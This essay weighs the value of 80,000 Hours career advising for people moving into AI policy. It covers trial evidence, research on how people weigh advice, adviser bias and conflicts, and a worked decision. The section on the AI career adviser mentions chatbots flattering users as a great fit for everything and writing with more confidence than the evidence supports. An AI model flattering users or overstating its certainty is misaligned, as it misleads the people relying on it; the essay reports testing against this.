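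AI policy looks a lot like the markets where displacement was worst, because educated people compete for a small number of posts. Advising can still do good there if it improves who gets hired. Animal Advocacy Careers values a placement at $37,500 by assuming that the person hired is at least 10 per cent better than the runner-up, earns $50,000 a year and stays for seven and a half years. The French trial measured employment rather than job performance, so it neither supports nor refutes the 10 per cent figure.

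### How much carries over to AI policy

The findings on planning probably apply best to AI policy advising. Writing down options and getting individual feedback should help a would-be policy analyst much as they help a student choosing a career, and neither depends on the number of vacancies.

The findings on employment apply less well to AI policy advising. Job-search programmes mostly help people who need work, and any reasonable job may count as a success. Applicants for AI policy advising often have a job already and want one of a few particular posts. If 5 per cent of them would get such a post without advice, odds 2.67 times as high would raise that to about 12 per cent, assuming the effect is as large in a much tougher market. Applicants were also motivated enough to seek advice, so encouragement may help them less than it helps someone worn down by unemployment, though preparing for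 rejection could still be useful.

The biggest gap in the evidence is that none of these trials isolates the effect of an adviser introducing someone to a hiring manager. Such introductions may be the most valuable thing an AI policy adviser can offer. The support that job-search programmes encourage people to seek comes largely from family and friends, who can keep an applicant motivated but can rarely get them a meeting with a Senate office.

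80,000 Hours has enough applicants to run a randomised trial, an idea it raised more than a decade ago. It could take 600 borderline applicants, offer calls to a random half and look up everyone's job two years later. That would give it roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 30 per cent in the share who had moved into relevant work. The 300 calls would be less than a quarter of the number it usually holds in a year. The result might not apply to the strongest applicants, but borderline applicants are the ones for whom it is hardest to decide whether to offer a call.

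## How much weight to give an adviser's recommendation

Until someone runs such a trial, an advisee has to judge a recommendation by asking how the adviser could know it is right. An adviser who says a Senate office is about to hire a technologist may have heard it from the office, but the same adviser would be guessing if they said the advisee would be happy there, because the two met only forty minutes ago.

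### What advisers know

Michelle Hutchinson, then head of advising at 80,000 Hours, had held hundreds of calls when she gave the podcast interview *Michelle Hutchinson on what people most often ask 80,000 Hours* (Hutchinson, Wiblin and colleagues, 2020). She thought a friend could often question a plan as well as an adviser could, and would know the person better. An adviser adds a reasonable view of the whole field and practice at finding the question a decision depends on.

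One of Hutchinson's advisees worked at a technology company and expected to move on in a couple of years. Hutchinson suggested applying to the AI company DeepMind straight away, and the advisee got a job there. She also met many people who had ruled themselves out of competitive jobs without applying. Encouraging them to apply can be good advice even if most are turned down, because an application takes a few hours and a job can last for years.

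Advisers also hear about jobs that outsiders don't. Habiba Islam, then also an adviser, said on a later 80,000 Hours podcast that she drew up shortlists for employers, occasionally for unadvertised jobs. But Hutchinson said in 2020 that the team knew far more about jobs in Washington, the San Francisco Bay Area, London and Oxford than elsewhere, and that she had little to offer people who already knew the field well.

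### Experiments on taking advice

Psychologists usually study advice with a simple task. A person estimates something, such as the distance between two cities, then hears another estimate and may revise their own. The "weight of advice" is the share of the gap between the two estimates that the person closes. Someone who guesses 200 miles, hears 300 and settles on 237 has given the advice a weight of 37 per cent.

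*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people gave advice a weight of 32 per cent when the adviser's description suggested low quality and 48 per cent when it suggested high quality. The average fell between those figures when people had no particular reason to think the adviser good or bad.

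If a person and their adviser are equally accurate and make unrelated errors, the best weight to give the adviser's recommendation is 50 per cent, because some of the errors cancel out. That would cut the person's typical error by 29 per cent, while a weight of 37 per cent would still cut it by 27. Giving the adviser too little weight matters more when the adviser is much more accurate. If the adviser's errors are typically half the size of the person's, the best weight is 80 per cent, which would cut the person's typical error by 55 per cent. A weight of 48 per cent would cut it by only 43.

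Averages also don't show that some people ignore advice altogether. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* cites research in which people often did not change their judgement at all and sometimes adopted the advice completely. Participants in the experiments in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* learned after each trial how they had done, and in one experiment researchers also told them how they compared with the adviser. They still favoured their own judgement without good reason, and on average missed 13 per cent of the possible gain in accuracy.

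A career choice differs from these tasks in several ways. Nobody can look up whether an engineer should have gone to work in Congress, as they could look up the distance between two cities, and the answer depends partly on what she wants from life. She also can't average two jobs as she could two estimates. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* points out that in most of these studies, the second opinion wasn't meant to help anyone decide.

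Career advisers and advisees also choose each other. 80,000 Hours prefers applicants who know and broadly accept its ideas, so adviser and advisee may well make the same mistakes, and combining their views then removes less of the error. The experiments are a good reason to take an adviser seriously on a factual question, such as how many people apply for a fellowship, but a much weaker reason to accept the career the adviser recommends.

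### What advisers can't see

An adviser usually has a form, a CV and about an hour of conversation. Hutchinson told 80,000 Hours listeners that she doubted advisers knew people well enough to tailor advice very precisely. She had considered offering about 20 hours per person, but thought the later hours would add less. She was also unsure whether people would want this from a stranger when they could find a mentor who knew them.

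Advisers rarely find out when they are wrong. If someone turns down a think-tank job on an adviser's recommendation, nobody sees how that job would have gone. Hutchinson learned of one mistake she made before joining 80,000 Hours only because the woman she advised ignored her. She had told the woman to learn more about the charity sector before founding a charity, but the woman started one anyway, found experienced mentors, and did extremely well.

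The recommendation can also depend on the adviser. Hutchinson said she leaned towards safer, more standard routes, while her colleague Robert Wiblin was much more willing to tell people to move country or try something new. She found it almost impossible to advise a student to leave university for an excellent job, because her own degree had mattered so much to her, though she admitted she had no good argument against leaving. In such cases, she asked what Wiblin would say. An advisee can similarly ask what a colleague who disagreed would recommend.

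An adviser's familiarity with a field may affect their recommendations as much as their temperament does. Hutchinson had worked at an Oxford research institute that studies global priorities, and she found it easier to move people into that field than into others because she knew its jobs and people. A former congressional staffer and a former machine-learning engineer could each make a good case for their own field.

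### The 2025 change of strategy

In early 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to put its new effort into helping people prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It considered AGI plausible by 2030 and thought too few people were working on the risks. Advisers would still speak to people interested in its other top problems, such as animal welfare, but would set a higher bar for applicants whose main interest was not AI.

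One critic agreed that the new work was valuable but wanted a separate organisation to do it. She argued that smaller groups could not quickly replace a broad service with thirteen years of experience and public trust. She also argued that if powerful AI was only five years away, the world would need specialists in nuclear weapons and pandemics too, including people who doubted that forecast.

80,000 Hours replied that it had considered a separate website and might still create one, but had to decide how to use the staff and audience it already had. It kept its older material online and said that work on nuclear and biological risks could count if it helped the arrival of AGI go well. It called the strategy a bet and accepted that it might lose part of its old audience.

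The reply is a fair defence of how an organisation spends its own time, but it doesn't settle what an advisee should do. Someone who has already chosen AI policy probably benefits from the change, because advisers now concentrate on that field. But the organisation already favours AI policy over public health, so an advisee choosing between the two should also speak to someone who chose public health.

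The strategy can also affect advice that seems purely practical. 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* suggests that people who expect the most important decisions within three to five years should consider a short master's degree over a long law degree or doctorate. A person who expects them in fifteen years could reasonably choose the doctorate. If an adviser recommends against a PhD, it's worth asking when they expect those decisions to be made.

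### Funders and employers

The invitation from 80,000 Hours does not name the donors who pay for the calls, though the organisation publishes a list elsewhere. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has funded both 80,000 Hours and Horizon, and is also an employer in the field. 80,000 Hours told its listeners that Alex Lawsen, who managed the advisers, left to join Coefficient Giving's AI governance team. The invitation lists Coefficient Giving, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the places where advisees now work, and AI policy would regulate the last two.

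None of this shows that anyone steers advisees dishonestly. People who care about the same problem often work together, and a funder can be right. But an adviser who mostly meets people from these organizations may hear too little from those who think the whole approach is mistaken.

Advising also belongs to the same 80,000 Hours programme as headhunting, so the programme's staff serve both job seekers and employers. Both sides lose from a bad match, which limits the conflict of interest. The conflict is more of a concern when an advisee should stay where they are, because no employer gains a candidate and the organisation's main measure of plan changes counts only new jobs and courses, not good advice to stay. An advisee can ask whether 80,000 Hours is helping the recommended employer to hire, and what would make staying the better choice.

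### When services agree

The services recommend each other. 80,000 Hours' *Many AI policy careers won't matter* links to Horizon's Emerging Tech Policy Careers site and to a course from BlueDot Impact, which teaches people about AI safety and governance. BlueDot Impact tells readers of its older guide to US policy careers to use Horizon's site instead. The older guide begins with an article by Niel Bowerman, who now runs 80,000 Hours.

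These recommendations are some evidence that the guides are good, since each organisation has a reputation to protect, but they are poor evidence that a particular claim is true. Suppose two advisers are each right 70 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, and the advisee starts with no idea of the answer. If the advisers reach the same answer independently, the chance that it is right rises to about 84 per cent. If the second adviser took the answer from the first one's guide, the chance stays at 70 per cent. A better second opinion would come from a congressional chief of staff who has never heard of these organisations, or a former fellow who disliked the job.

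### People who followed advice

Some advisees are glad that someone challenged them. Cullen O'Keefe, now research director at the Institute for Law & AI, says in the invitation that advising showed him he had more job options than he had thought, even though he was already deeply involved in effective altruism. Hutchinson recalled a man who was considering sustainability consulting but soon took a job she thought would do much more good. He told her that advising was the medicine he hadn't wanted but needed.

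These people may overestimate the adviser's influence. Islam said that people often estimate a 90 per cent chance that they would be doing something else without the advising, and that staff typically lower this to about 30 per cent after investigating. She thought the service more often got people to a job sooner than changed their direction entirely.

In *My mistakes on the path to impact*, Denise Melchin describes how she deferred too much. She stopped her political work in about 2014 because she believed that people in effective altruism saw little value in it. She let her grades slide, and in the year after her final internship she applied for only about seven jobs, all at effective altruist organisations. She reached the last stage four times but got no offers. Almost three years after graduating, she became a data analyst in the British civil service, where she was much happier and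 was soon promoted. She now thinks that her old political contacts could have led to valuable career paths.

She blames the version of 80,000 Hours' ideas that circulated among her friends and colleagues, so her account isn't evidence that an advising call misled her. She notes that the organisation's written advice was to keep your options open and have a backup plan. *The career and the community* (2019) describes the general problem that what a community admires acts as a strong recommendation, whatever is in its guides. An advisee may take an adviser's "consider a think tank" as an instruction if they also see everyone at a party admire think-tank staff.

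Deference can be a mistake even when it does less harm. Richard Ngo writes in *Lessons from my time in effective altruism* that he entered AI safety after accepting several arguments that he had never properly examined and now thinks are false. He still found work fairly easily, including two years on DeepMind's safety team.

80,000 Hours itself warns against this kind of deference. In its introduction to a set of career interviews, it told readers never to put much weight on any single piece of advice (80,000 Hours, 2019). Lawsen discussed a list of common career mistakes on an 80,000 Hours podcast, and the first was taking the organisation's own rankings too seriously.

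### The AI career adviser

People who can't get a call, or don't want to wait for one, can use an AI adviser. 80,000 Hours launched a trial version called AdvisorBot in late 2025. The current version runs on Anthropic's Claude Fable model, searches the job board, remembers earlier conversations and can email users about deadlines, according to Addison, Luca and Cheng (2026), in *AI Uplift for Careers (Free 80,000 Hours Career advising without an application)*. Users can choose to share their details with the headhunters. Staff may review conversations, so the AI adviser is a bad place to discuss a confidential dispute with an employer.

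Chatbots tend to tell people that they are a great fit for everything. The developers test for this with invented users who correctly suspect that a job is too much of a stretch for now, and check that the AI doesn't offer them empty encouragement. Addison and colleagues don't report how often it passes. The test also doesn't check whether the AI discourages good candidates who underrate themselves. Hutchinson found that there are many of them, and a useful adviser has to distinguish them from people whose doubts are correct.

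Users rated the AI adviser an average of 6.0 out of 7 in 911 responses, almost the same as the 6.03 for human calls in 2024. The comparison means little, because users are asked for a rating after the AI's fourth message, when people who gave up early have left and nobody has yet tried the advice. Addison, who wrote the announcement, warns that he has seen the AI write things with a confidence that did not match the evidence, and he recommends discussing its conclusions with a friend or mentor.

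The AI can't serve as an independent check on 80,000 Hours either. Addison says the AI's knowledge of the organisation's ideas comes largely from its training data. It will help a user find a job in animal welfare if they ask for one, but if they ask which problem to work on, it will raise AI safety.

An AI assistant can compare a dozen job advertisements at any hour. On a call, a human adviser can also offer to introduce someone to a hiring manager, pass on what an employer said last week, and notice that the advisee sounds miserable when describing their supposedly ideal job. Someone who mainly needs to organise their thoughts can start with the AI and save the call for questions that need a person.

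### A worked decision

Suppose a 42-year-old software engineer in Denver, a US citizen, earns $180,000 and wants to work on AI policy. She could take a one-year fellowship in a congressional office at $90,000, take a think-tank job at $120,000, or keep her current job. After an hour-long call, an adviser recommends the fellowship. She writes down the adviser's claims and decides how to treat each one before she looks for evidence.

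| The adviser's claim | What she does with it | What would change her choice |
|---|---|---|
| "You don't need policy experience to apply." | Verifies this rule with the fellowship itself | A requirement she can't meet rules the fellowship out |
| "Offices want engineers, and most fellows stay in policy." | Relies on it provisionally, and asks for recent numbers | If few recent fellows stayed, the think tank looks better |
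| "You'd enjoy Congress." | Tests it through small projects and talks with people who do the work | If she dislikes the work, she drops the fellowship |
| "A year on half pay is worth it." | Decides alone, after talking to her family | If they can't afford it, she stays put for now |

The second claim needs checking, because 80,000 Hours itself says that technical expertise matters more in think tanks and federal agencies than in most congressional jobs. The adviser may know of an office that is an exception. She asks the adviser which office it is, how many fellows the adviser has in mind and when they finished. She then asks the fellowship what happened to everyone in its last two groups.

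To test her fit, she spends one evening writing a one-page brief on an AI bill for a reader with five minutes. She then spends two weekends on a longer paper about testing AI systems. The brief is closer to congressional work, and the paper is closer to think-tank work. She asks a former staffer and a think-tank researcher to criticise both. She also speaks to three former fellows, including one who left policy, whom she found without the adviser's help. Islam recommends starting with short tests like this and gradually putting in more time.

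She can do all this without resigning. Brundage (2024), who worked on AI policy at OpenAI when he wrote his advice, says people can probably publish on the subject while doing another job. He also warns against settling on one dream role in a field that changes so quickly. She therefore applies for both jobs, since applying doesn't commit her to either.

The cost of each successful move into policy depends heavily on the hiring rate. The fellowship would cost her $90,000 in lost pay, and she expects to lose another $60,000 looking for an engineering job if it leads nowhere. With a 40 per cent chance of a policy job afterwards, the expected cost is $126,000, or $315,000 per success. With a 70 per cent chance, the expected cost is $108,000, or about $154,000 per success. These sums ignore any later difference in pay. An adviser cannot tell her how much a policy career is worth to her, because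 that depends on her values.

Her choice still depends partly on her attitude to risk and politics, including whether she minds the party label that comes with most jobs in Congress. She may believe that the biggest decisions on AI will come within three years and still refuse to spend her children's college savings on a 40 per cent chance of taking part in them.

She would take the fellowship if most recent fellows had stayed in policy, her short brief went well and her family could manage the year. She would choose the think tank if she enjoyed the long paper more and its reviewers thought it was good, or if few fellows had found policy jobs. If she liked neither kind of work, she would stay where she is. A second adviser who repeated the first one's reasons should barely change her mind, but she should lean more towards Congress if she learned that a committee had started drafting a major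 AI bill and wanted a technologist.

Before deciding, she asks her manager about unpaid leave and learns that the company would hold her job for a year. That removes the $60,000 risk and cuts the cost per successful move from $315,000 to $225,000, even if the chance of a policy job is only 40 per cent. The adviser had no way of knowing about the leave.
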